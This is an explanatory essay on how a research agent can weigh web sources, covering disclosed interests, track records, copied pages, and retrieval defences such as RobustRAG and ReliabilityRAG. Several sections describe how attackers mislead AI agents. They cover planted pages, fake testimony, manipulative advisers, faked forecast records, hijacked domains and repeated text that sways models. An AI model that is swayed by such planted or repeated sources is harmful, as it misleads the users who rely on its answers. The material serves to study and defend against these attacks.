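Finding an interest is much more informative than finding none, because disclosures are often incomplete. Among 500 studies, Teimouri and colleagues found 63 that openly named the meat industry as a funder, but only 33 of those also declared a conflict of interest. An agent that reads only the conflict statement will therefore miss many ties. For another 99 studies, Teimouri and colleagues couldn't determine whether there was a tie. Nejstgaard and colleagues found that 35% of 4,936 trials reported no funding source.

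Suppose 20% of sources have a tie to the product they discuss, and half of those disclose it. Finding a tie raises the probability that a source has one from 20% to nearly 100%, but finding none lowers it only to 11%. Planted sources disclose far less. If only one tie in 20 is discoverable, finding none lowers the probability only to 19%. When a search finds no tie, the agent should record the source's interests as unknown rather than absent.

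Attackers can also fake testimony against interest. A seller can pose as a loyal customer of a rival brand who reluctantly admits that the seller's product is better. The agent should confirm the speaker's identity and interest, as it would a credential, before giving such a statement extra weight. Even a genuine admission may serve another interest. For example, a manufacturer may criticise its old model because it is about to launch a new one.

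### Do language models discount motivated speakers?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a mathematical model of a rational listener. In it, a speaker decides what to recommend by weighing two gains:

value to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's own gain

Here λ measures benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener estimates how good the product is from the recommendation, λ, and what the speaker stands to earn.

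In short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied who made a recommendation and what that person would earn from it. GPT-4o's judgements closely matched the rational listener's (correlation 0.91). Models trained to reason at length did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for two OpenAI models and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then gave three models the transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell below 0.2. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. The models also did worse with longer transcripts, perhaps because other details distracted them. The correlations measure how well a model's opinion of a product fits its own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives, not whether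 the opinion is correct. A model might also have had good reasons to depart from the formula, such as signs that the speaker knew the product well.

These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, gave them advice that was either helpful or deliberately harmful. Without advice, the six models succeeded about 71% of the time. The table shows their approximate average success with advice.

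| Advice | No defence | Warning that advice may be manipulative | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the harmful adviser's recommended actions −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. But they didn't use this ability while doing the task, and neither did the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

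In the separate evaluation, one model call extracts the recommended action, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without seeing the advice. A formula then combines the results and updates an estimate of the adviser's intentions. On average, most of the benefit of good advice disappeared, although Robinson and colleagues say the method largely retains it. The loss did little harm here because the models could do most of the tasks alone. A research agent searches because it doesn't know the answer, so it would lose more by ignoring its sources. A designer could still have recommendations rated without the adviser's arguments, while letting the agent keep any evidence it can check.

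Models may also judge motives too generously. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), Gemma 4 and four Claude models rated motives while playing human respondents, and they reported less malice and more virtue than real people did. Playing a respondent isn't the same as judging the author of a web page, but it would still be risky to rely on a model to suspect bad motives unprompted.

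The agent itself may have an interest if the company that runs it takes money to promote products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models on sponsored recommendations and found that a user could remove the effect of sponsorship with a request of about thirty tokens, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

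## Track records

When both sides of a dispute have a stake in the answer, or neither does, an agent can still compare how often each source has been right before. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence a novice can get. But a novice who can't tell whether an expert's present claim is true would seem unable to judge the expert's earlier claims either.

Goldman answers that a claim a novice can't check at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will know. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how to repair an air-conditioning system can see that it works again after a repair. If a person repeatedly makes such claims and turns out to be right, a novice can infer that this person has some special way of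 knowing, without learning what it is.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for an expert's success when there were many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon chose among indefinitely many sequences of steps. Goldman adds that a novice who has verified a few experts can use them to find others, since the people those experts trained or vouch for probably have similar knowledge.

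He admits that novices can seldom look up a record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. An agent often can look up a source's record and check it against later events. It can confirm that the Reuters reporters were right about the cancer agency's plans for aspartame, because the agency listed the sweetener as possibly carcinogenic in July 2023. This one success shows that the reporters can find out what an agency will do, but not that they understand toxicology.

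Levy points out that even simple records can be hard to read. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but the car may not have needed them. In long-running disputes, the two sides often disagree about what counts as success. One estimate linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, yet other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If an economist had predicted that the recession would increase deaths, an agent therefore couldn't say whether the prediction was right. Levy also suspects that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That is a good reason not to expect track records to settle the debate about climate policy, but most of an agent's questions have never had that much attention.

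### Keeping a record

To use track records regularly, an agent needs a store of results that lasts from one task to the next. Each entry should contain the exact claim, its date and subject, who made it, and what would show it to be right or wrong. A few precautions keep the record honest:

- The agent should decide what counts as success before it looks up the outcome, because a vague forecast can seem right whatever happens.
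- It should choose claims without regard to how they turned out, for instance by taking every forecast a site published in a certain month. Famous successes and failures are the easiest to find and the least typical.
- It should work from a copy that an independent archive saved before the outcome was known, since a site can edit its old pages.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this outcome-based rating. The simplest score is the share of claims that were right, but that would give a source with three successes out of three a perfect 100%. A standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any results come in. The estimate is then

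estimated reliability = (number right + 1) / (number checked + 2)

A source that was right 18 times out of 20 scores 19/22, or 0.86, and one that was right three times out of three scores 4/5, or 0.80. The longer record scores higher despite its two mistakes. The agent can also be much surer of it, as the third column of the table shows.

| Record | Estimate from a uniform prior | 95% likely to be at least | Estimate if typical sources are right 60% of the time |
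|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 3 out of 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 18 out of 20 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 180 out of 200 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The last column replaces the uniform prior with one based on similar sources, treating each source as if the agent had already checked ten of its claims and found six right. A designer who has measured how reliable such sources usually are should use a prior like this, because it makes a big difference to short records and hardly any to long ones.

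If a source is equally reliable about true and false claims, the agent can convert these estimates into likelihood ratios. When the source with 18 successes asserts a claim, the agent multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.86/0.14, or about 6. When the source with three successes denies the claim, the agent divides the odds by 4. An agent that starts at even odds and hears from both sources ends up only about 61% confident in the first source's answer.

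Errors in the agent's own checking limit what a track record can show. Von Sydow and colleagues note that rating sources by outcomes assumes the final outcomes are certain. Outcomes are rarely completely certain. If the agent wrongly marks one yes/no claim in ten, even a perfect source will score only about 90%.

### Easy questions and new subjects

Suppose a commentator predicts every year for 20 years that there will be no recession, and recessions occur in two of them. The commentator has been right 18 times out of 20, which gives the same 0.86 as before, but would have made the same prediction whatever was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An agent can notice this only if it keeps separate counts for years with a recession and years without one. Doctors judge a pregnancy test the same way, using separate accuracy rates for women who are pregnant and women who aren't.

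An agent can use the Brier score to judge forecasts that come with a probability. In one common version, the score is 1 minus the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.91 if the event doesn't happen and 0.51 if it does. Someone who gave a 10% chance of recession every year would average 0.91 over 20 years if two of those years had recessions, with no insight into any particular year. A forecaster's score therefore means little until the agent compares it with the score of such a simple rule, or with other people's scores on the same questions.

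A track record can understate an expert's ability. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a leading scientist may work only on extremely difficult problems and so have a worse record than a less able colleague. Experts may also air their controversial opinions more often than their settled ones, because the public finds the controversial ones more interesting, so a record of public statements would understate how much they know.

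Records, like credentials, transfer poorly between subjects, so an agent can give less weight to results from a neighbouring subject. If it decides that ten results in one subject count as one in another, 18 out of 20 becomes 1.8 out of 2, and the estimate drops from 0.86 to 0.70. A designer could estimate the right weight by checking how well sources' scores in one subject predict their scores in the other.

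### Early luck

Most philosophers who worry about track records worry that novices can't find or assess them. Huang argues that records can mislead even when they are fully public and correctly scored.

The argument rests on a computer simulation in which a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possible answers, from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, some more accurately than others. Each also averages the opinions of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far, a group that ranges from the top 5% of the community to the top half, depending on the scientist. They then combine this average with their own conclusion, and they differ in how much weight they give each.

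Huang ran the simulation 600 times for 100 rounds each and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked each other but ignored each other's opinions. Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate on average. It also made scientists' standing among their colleagues a much weaker guide to their accuracy.

Some scientists do well in the first few rounds by luck, and the others quickly move towards their opinions. After that, everyone believes much the same thing, so further predictions hardly distinguish them. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it takes a very long record to show that someone who says 70% is more accurate than someone who says 72%.

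Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before consulting anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their informants at random, because they sometimes listened to people who were usually wrong. Huang concedes that waiting is often impractical, and discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman with more optimistic results. In that model, people learn slowly whom to consult, so early luck is less likely to spread.

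A research agent's opinion, by contrast, doesn't normally influence its sources. But its sources do read one another, so a good reputation among experts may partly reflect early luck. The agent can also mistake luck for reliability in its own checks. If it checks three yes/no claims from each of 100 sources that are only guessing, about 12 of them will get all three right, and the formula above would give each of those an estimate of 0.80. A uniform prior corrects for a short record, but not for picking the best of many. An agent that picks sources this way should use a prior based on all 100, or test the ones that did well again on new claims.

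### Rating a source by one's own beliefs

Verified outcomes are scarce, so an agent may be tempted to judge a source by whether it agrees with what the agent already believes. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. It seems reasonable for Anna to trust the acquaintance a little less and to become very slightly less sure of her own belief. People reason roughly like this in experiments, including those in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018).

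The philosopher Erik Olsson turned this habit into a mathematical model. Let P be the hearer's probability that a claim is true, and T the hearer's average estimate of the source's reliability. When the source asserts the claim,

new P = T × P / (T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P))

The hearer also updates their trust in the source, reweighting each possible reliability x in proportion to x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P), where P is the probability they already gave the claim. A source therefore gains trust by asserting what the hearer already thinks probable. Suppose the hearer starts with no opinion on the claim and mild trust in the source, and the source makes three separate reports in favour of the claim.

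| Reports so far | Probability of the claim | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |

The hearer is now fairly sure of the claim and trusts the source more than before, though nobody has checked anything. The first report made the claim seem likelier, and the hearer then trusted the source more because its later reports matched a claim that already seemed likelier, so a source that repeated the same lie would have produced the same table.

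*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated hearers who each received ten reports from one source. The sources ranged from always wrong to always right. Merdes and colleagues report that hearers who adjusted their trust in their source were about as accurate as hearers who never did. Hearers who began by mildly trusting a source that always lied did not discover that it lied. Starting with neither trust nor distrust would not have helped, because in this model such a hearer learns nothing from the source.

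Telling the hearers in advance how often claims of that kind were true helped them estimate the source's reliability, but had only a limited effect on the accuracy of their beliefs. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the hearers relied so heavily on this knowledge that they almost ignored the source's reports.

In a later simulation, von Sydow and colleagues let 50 hearers, whose only motive was accuracy, talk to each other. Those who adjusted their trust reached the right answer sooner at first. In some runs, however, the group split permanently into camps with opposite beliefs, because each camp had come to treat the other's statements as evidence that the opposite was true.

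A research agent is prone to judging sources by whether they agree with what it already believes, because a language model has absorbed opinions on almost everything. If its training text contained a popular error, it will trust sources that repeat the error more and sources that correct it less. The agent should therefore score a source only on claims it has settled by some other means, and never on the claim in dispute. It can reasonably make an exception for beliefs with overwhelming independent support. For example, it should trust a site less for saying the earth is flat, even if it hasn't measured the earth itself.

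### Ratings that others keep

An agent that has no record of a source's past reliability can use ratings compiled by others. NewsGuard employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). Media Bias/Fact Check sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility. The two services' ratings correlate at 0.81.

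These ratings are only partly track records. NewsGuard also considers whether a site is open about its standards and corrects its mistakes, and MBFC considers a site's traffic and age. Both rate whole sites, so an agent can't use them to judge whether a newspaper with good political reporters is also careful about medicine. The ratings are probably still better than popular opinion. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), people without expertise marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, probably because the names were familiar.

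Asking a language model to rate a site from memory is a poor substitute. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the addresses of 7,523 news sites. On the sites that all nine rated, the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Some models rated sites they had failed to identify, and five mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.88, between one model's ratings and MBFC's, but for only eight well-known brands.

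Models are better at recognising unreliable news sites than reliable ones. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The models identified 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also labelled a third of the reliable ones unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones, and Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias. A designer who relies on models' ratings for political questions should measure this bias first.

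An agent can rate a new site that has no existing rating by checking its articles. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) had a language model check articles from 300 sites for false claims, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, without telling it which site they came from. Articles from the same year as the newest one had full weight, those from the year before had half, and those from nine years before had a tenth. A simple classifier then sorted the sites into MBFC's three levels with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5 when it judged up to five articles per site.

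The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the classifier had learned from MBFC's ratings and GPT-5.5 had not. Still, the method was 92% accurate on 60 sites whose articles were published after the model that checked them was released. Every misjudged site that the researchers examined had fewer than eight articles. They had only one article from Fox News, which MBFC rates as low in credibility. That article was accurate and neutral, so the classifier rated the whole site highly.

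### How sources game a record

The easiest way to build a good record is to tell the truth about things that don't matter. A site can use a language model to write hundreds of correct articles about opening hours and exchange rates for almost nothing, then publish one false article about where to send money. After 50 correct claims, the formula gives the site 51/52, or 98%, but those claims are no guide to what it will do when it would gain from lying. An agent should treat high-stakes claims as a separate subject and give little credit for facts that anyone could have copied.

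Forecasts are harder to copy, but somebody who controls many sites can fake a good record without knowing the future. Suppose 1,024 blogs predict each week whether a share price will rise or fall, and the blogs that have been right so far always split evenly between the two. After ten weeks, one blog will have been right every time, and the owner can delete the rest. Goldman's argument that such a record is unlikely to be luck holds only if the novice didn't find the forecaster because of that record. The agent should therefore give much more weight to predictions that come true after it starts following a source than to earlier ones.

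A source with a bad record can change its name. With a uniform prior, a site that was right twice in ten attempts has an estimated accuracy of 0.25, while a site with no history gets 0.50, so the first site gains by starting again. Designers can remove this incentive by basing the starting estimate on how past newcomers have performed, including renamed sources with bad records. Honest newcomers then take longer to earn trust, but the agent can spare some of them this delay if it can confirm who runs the site.

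Attackers can also take over a trusted site's reputation by breaking into the site, as the airline scammers did, or by buying its address. The site's record reflects the work of its earlier writers, so it is weak evidence about whoever controls the address now. An agent should start a new record when a site changes owner, and be suspicious if the site suddenly changes subject. Giving recent articles more weight also helps, but it makes the rating easier to change. One site that Eldifrawi and colleagues studied had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article made up 71% of the total weight, so a mistake about it was enough to change the site's rating. An attacker could use the same weighting to repair a bad reputation by publishing a few accurate articles.

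### When a reputation deters lying

A good name can also give its owner a reason to be honest. Lying doesn't pay if

gain from the lie < chance of exposure × (value of the present name − value of a fresh one)

Suppose a product-testing site would earn $20,000 by recommending a bad product, but has a 30% chance of being caught and losing its name, which is worth $100,000 in future income. If a new name would be worth nothing, the expected loss is $30,000 and the site does better by staying honest. If the owner could start again under a name worth $60,000, the expected loss falls to $12,000, which is less than the $20,000 gain from lying.

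Reputation therefore deters lying least where a lie is very profitable or hard to expose, and where the source has little future to lose. A fake shop set up to vanish within a month has no reputation to protect, and neither do pranksters who aren't trying to earn trust. Reputation also deters lying only if it depends on accuracy. An expert witness who works for the defence, for instance, protects her reputation by being useful to defence lawyers.

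Agents themselves affect this calculation. If they forget every source at the end of each task, a site that deceives them loses nothing when they later discover the truth. A site can lose much of its audience over one exposed lie if many agents share a record of verified mistakes. However, anyone who wanted to ruin a competitor would be tempted to manipulate that record.

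## Independent agreement

Few sources have a track record long enough to settle a dispute, but an agent can nearly always find more pages that take a side. If five pages say one thing and two say the opposite, siding with the five can be a mistake, as two examples from Goldman show. A guru's devoted followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a novice who asks a hundred of them learns no more than by asking the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it once, if none of the four looked into it.

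A very reliable source can agree with another and still add no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a follower who always agrees with a guru, and so is right exactly as often as the guru. He uses it to answer the view that every reliable person who agrees should add something. A model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner works roughly this way, giving some weight to everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess.

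### When a second opinion adds evidence

Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim, H. A novice who knows only what X believes should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

A novice who knows what both believe needs the same ratio for the two beliefs together. The probability that both believe H is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. This holds whether H is true or false, so the joint ratio equals the ratio for X alone multiplied by

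P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

This second ratio measures all the evidence that Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether or not H is true, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. What Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector may agree with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but it does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, so the ratio is 80/80 or 40/40, which is still 1. Y adds evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

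Goldman describes two ways Y can agree with X independently. Y may reach the belief without relying on X at all, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that runs its own experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

The source in the first section asserted 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If an agent starts at even odds on a claim, it should be 70% confident after one page like that asserts it and 98.6% confident after five independent ones do, because each page multiplies the odds by 7/3. But if the other four pages copied the first, the agent should still be only 70% confident.

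Suppose two independent pages contradict those five copies. The two pages multiply the odds in favour of their answer by 49/9, and the single origin behind the five copies multiplies those odds by 3/7. The odds are then 7 to 3, so the agent should be 70% confident that the two pages are right. If it counted all seven pages as independent, it would be only 7% confident in them.

The agent usually won't be sure whether a page is a copy. Suppose each of the four later pages has a 50% chance of having copied the first, and is otherwise independent. Such a page will agree with the first 85% of the time if the claim is true and 65% if it is false, a ratio of about 1.3. The second page raises the agent's confidence from 70% to 75%, whereas an independent page would raise it to 84%. All five pages together bring it to 87%.

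Goldman concludes that a novice can reasonably side with the majority when nearly all experts agree and have probably checked each other's work. He thinks experts are much more often split more evenly, and that a smaller group can then outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, he would not favour creationism even if its scientific supporters outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that the creationists depend more on their leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people may presume independence until they have evidence against it. That seems risky on the web, where copying takes almost no effort, and an agent can often look for signs of it.

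### Followers who choose well

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can still count as evidence and that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's weather forecast example. People who cannot forecast the weather may still be good judges of forecasters. If they repeat a forecast because they know the forecaster is usually right, their agreement gives a newcomer some evidence.

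Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be competent or guessing. Competent forecasters are right 90% of the time and guessers 50%, so the forecast has a 70% chance of being right. Then a neighbour who knows nothing about weather repeats it. If people like this neighbour repeat competent forecasters four times as often as guessers, the chance that the forecaster is competent rises to 80%, and the chance that the forecast is right rises to 82%.

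This example actually fits Goldman's formula. The neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one, because competent forecasters make more true ones. Coady's point still shows that somebody can add evidence without knowing anything about the subject. But even a million good judges of forecasters could not raise the probability that the forecast is true above 90%, because they can only establish that the forecaster is competent. A second competent forecaster who independently reached the same answer would raise it to about 99%.

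In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett sets out and criticises a similar argument by Jennifer Lackey, who distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence. Someone who depends autonomously on a source judges whether it is reliable, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it says with what they already believe. Lackey thinks their agreement can count even if their belief comes entirely from that source. Someone who merely repeats the source adds nothing, but Lackey says we can explain this without a principle about independence, because such a person is irrational and so not the equal of the person they copy.

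Barnett replies that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. He imagines a student, Beth, who gets five out of every six logic questions right, and a classmate, Chad, who agrees with her. If Chad copies blindly, their shared answer has an 83% chance of being right, the same as Beth's alone. If Chad works independently and is just as good, the chance is 96%. If Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake and never changes a correct answer, the chance is 91% when they agree.

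Barnett also considers a case in which Chad checks how reliable Beth is and then copies whatever she writes. The result of that check is evidence in Beth's favour. But once we know the result, Chad's matching answer adds nothing, and we would have the same evidence if he had missed the exam.

An agent can apply this to a news site that reprints stories from an agency. Suppose the agency's story has a 70% chance of being true. If the site's editor would reprint 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, the reprint doubles the odds and raises the chance to 82%. If the editor would reprint 80% of stories whether or not they were true, the chance stays at 70%.

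The agent also needs to account for editors who rejected the story. If ten careful editors considered it separately and only five ran it, the chance that it is true falls to about 24%, because most of them would have run it if it were true. A search normally returns the five reprints but not the five rejections.

### Agreement without copying

Sources can make the same mistake even if none of them has copied another. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. Barnett says an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Because the millions all use the same method, they are either all right or all wrong about the chicken.

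Two research teams that analyse the same survey are not fully independent, because any flaw in the survey affects both. The same is true of two websites whose owners asked the same language model to write about a subject. An agent's designer can make the mistake of running one model five times and treating its answers as independent opinions. Even different models share many errors, as Yang and Menczer found with ratings of news sites.

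Sources with different weaknesses give stronger evidence when they agree. Barnett imagines two students who each get a sixth of the questions wrong, but never the same ones. If they give the same answer, it must be right. Real sources are never quite like this, but an agent can look for ones that come close. For example, in a study of people who consume aspartame, its effect may be hard to separate from that of being overweight. An experiment on animals avoids that problem, but its results may not apply to people. If the two agree, that is better evidence than agreement between two studies of people that could both have the same flaw.

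How far an agent can rely on a majority also depends on how the sources in it learn from each other. In *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, Mayo-Wilson (2013) modelled scientists who each study one question and have to ask colleagues about the others. The reliability of rules such as believing the apparent majority depended strongly on how often the scientists miscommunicated and on whether they talked mainly to others in their own field. A designer therefore shouldn't expect that reducing the weight given to agreement by one fixed amount will suit every subject.

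### What language models do with repetition

Repetition alone may sway a language model that reads five copies of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They asked about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and products, so that the models could not answer from memory. Each question came with two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

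Every model preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether named people or social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The researchers then had one government agency contradict one or two social media accounts, and varied how often the accounts' table appeared.

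| Support for the social media answer | Average change in the models' preference | Answer they now preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing the same account's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second account with its own copy. Naming a second account without repeating the table had little effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of sources. Ignoring the second account may be reasonable, since two anonymous accounts with identical tables could belong to one person, but an account provides no new evidence by repeating its own table.

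Nothing in these tables showed which answer was right, so a careful model would often have declined to choose. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option and gave no source names, eight of the 13 models assigned it an average probability below 10%, and the other five assigned it between 20% and 59%. Adding source names made little difference for most models.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer a question with a repeated table as it would have answered without the repetition, then combined this training with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility.

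When a government source was compared with a repeated, unsourced table, training reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 (79.2%). The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the opposing source was a social media account, the reduction was 78.3%. The training examples included only newspapers and named people, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. However, the trained model also responded less to a second account with its own table, so it may ignore independent evidence as well as copies.

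The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the models in current research agents. They also had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Song and colleagues' experiment, which included GPT-5.6 Luna, suggests that source labels still sway newer models, but it did not test repetition. A designer can easily rebuild the three layouts in the table and try them on the agent's own model, letting it reason as it normally would.

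Dealing with copies before the model reads them would be safer still. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple test. On the web, though, copies are seldom identical, and deleting them without regard to source would lose track of who repeated what.

### Tracing pages to their origins

An agent can make this a separate step between searching and answering. For each claim that matters to its answer, it should:

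1. Follow the citations on each page until it reaches whoever made the observation, ran the study or took the decision, and group the pages that lead to the same place.
2. Compare the wording of the pages. A long passage that two pages share, and that neither presents as a quotation, suggests that one copied the other or that both copied a third.
3. Look for errors that several pages share, such as a misspelt name or a wrong total.
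4. Put the pages in order of date, using archived copies where possible, to see which could have copied which.
5. Ask how the author of each remaining page could have known the claim was true. A page with no plausible answer probably got it from somewhere else.

A shared error is much better evidence of copying than a shared truth. Suppose one writer in 1,000 would make a certain mistake on their own. Two independent writers would both make it once in a million cases, but if one copied the other and kept any mistakes, both would have it once in 1,000. Finding the mistake on both pages therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 1,000. In the earlier heat pump example, the repair firm's blog miscalculated a percentage as "nearly 40%". If another page says that nearly 40% of repair calls concern this brand, the number almost certainly came from the blog, even if the page cites no source and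 is worded differently.

The agent should group claims rather than whole pages. The two articles about aspartame probably both rely on the French study, but the Reuters reporters had separately learned what the cancer agency was about to announce. Barnett likewise says we should assess the independence of opinions rather than sources, since Chad may copy Beth on one question and work out the next for himself.

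Once the agent has grouped the pages, it can use one likelihood ratio for each origin. It can add a little for a page whose author probably checked the claim before repeating it. If it can't tell whether a page is a copy, it should use a reduced ratio, such as the 1.3 calculated above.

If an agent finds no common origin for two sources, that is only weak evidence that they are independent. Suppose half the pages on a subject are copies and the agent can recognise 60% of the copies. A page that looks original still has a 29% chance of being a copy. Anyone can now use a language model to reword a page in seconds and give each version its own citations. If this reduced the share of copies that the agent recognises to 10%, that chance would rise to 47%.

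The agent can also group pages that it should have kept apart. Two reporters at the same press conference will quote the same sentences, although each can confirm that the speaker said them. The agent can't trace some claims to their origin, because a site has deleted the first report or a journalist has promised a source anonymity. Publishers can also change the date on a page, and an archived copy only proves that the page existed by a certain day, not that it was first published then.

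Tracing takes many extra searches, so the agent should trace a claim only when the number of origins could change the answer. It should also remember which query led to each page, because the query may have come from a planted page, as in the fusion example.

### Reading each page separately

Some defences have the model answer the question from each page separately, then look for agreement among the answers. A planted page can affect only the answer drawn from it, not how the model reads the other pages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call their version RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For some questions, they can prove that a given number of planted pages cannot spoil the final answer.

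The simplest case is a multiple-choice question on which each page gets one vote. Suppose ten pages split 7–2–1 between three answers, and an attacker can replace pages. The attacker does the most damage by replacing a page that gives the leading answer with one that gives the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The leading answer still wins after two replacements (5–4–1) but loses after three (4–5–1). In general, the leading answer is safe if its original lead is more than twice the number of replaced pages.

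Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds pages at any rank and so pushes the lowest-ranked pages out of the results. In that case, they count only the honest pages that are sure to remain. The answer is safe if it leads among those pages by more than the number of planted pages.

Most questions don't come with a list of possible answers, and a program can't easily count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without rereading the pages. A second version, for longer answers, combines the model's next-word predictions across the pages.

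In tests that mostly assumed one bad passage among ten, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On the RealtimeQA question set, it answered 71% of questions correctly when nothing was planted, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. These tests used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all now old.

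Reducing pages to keywords loses much of their content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the answers from individual pages only to decide which pages to keep. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest group of pages with no contradictions between them. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with higher-ranked search results. For example, if pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are pages 1, 2 and 5, it keeps the first group. The answering model then reads the pages that were kept in full.

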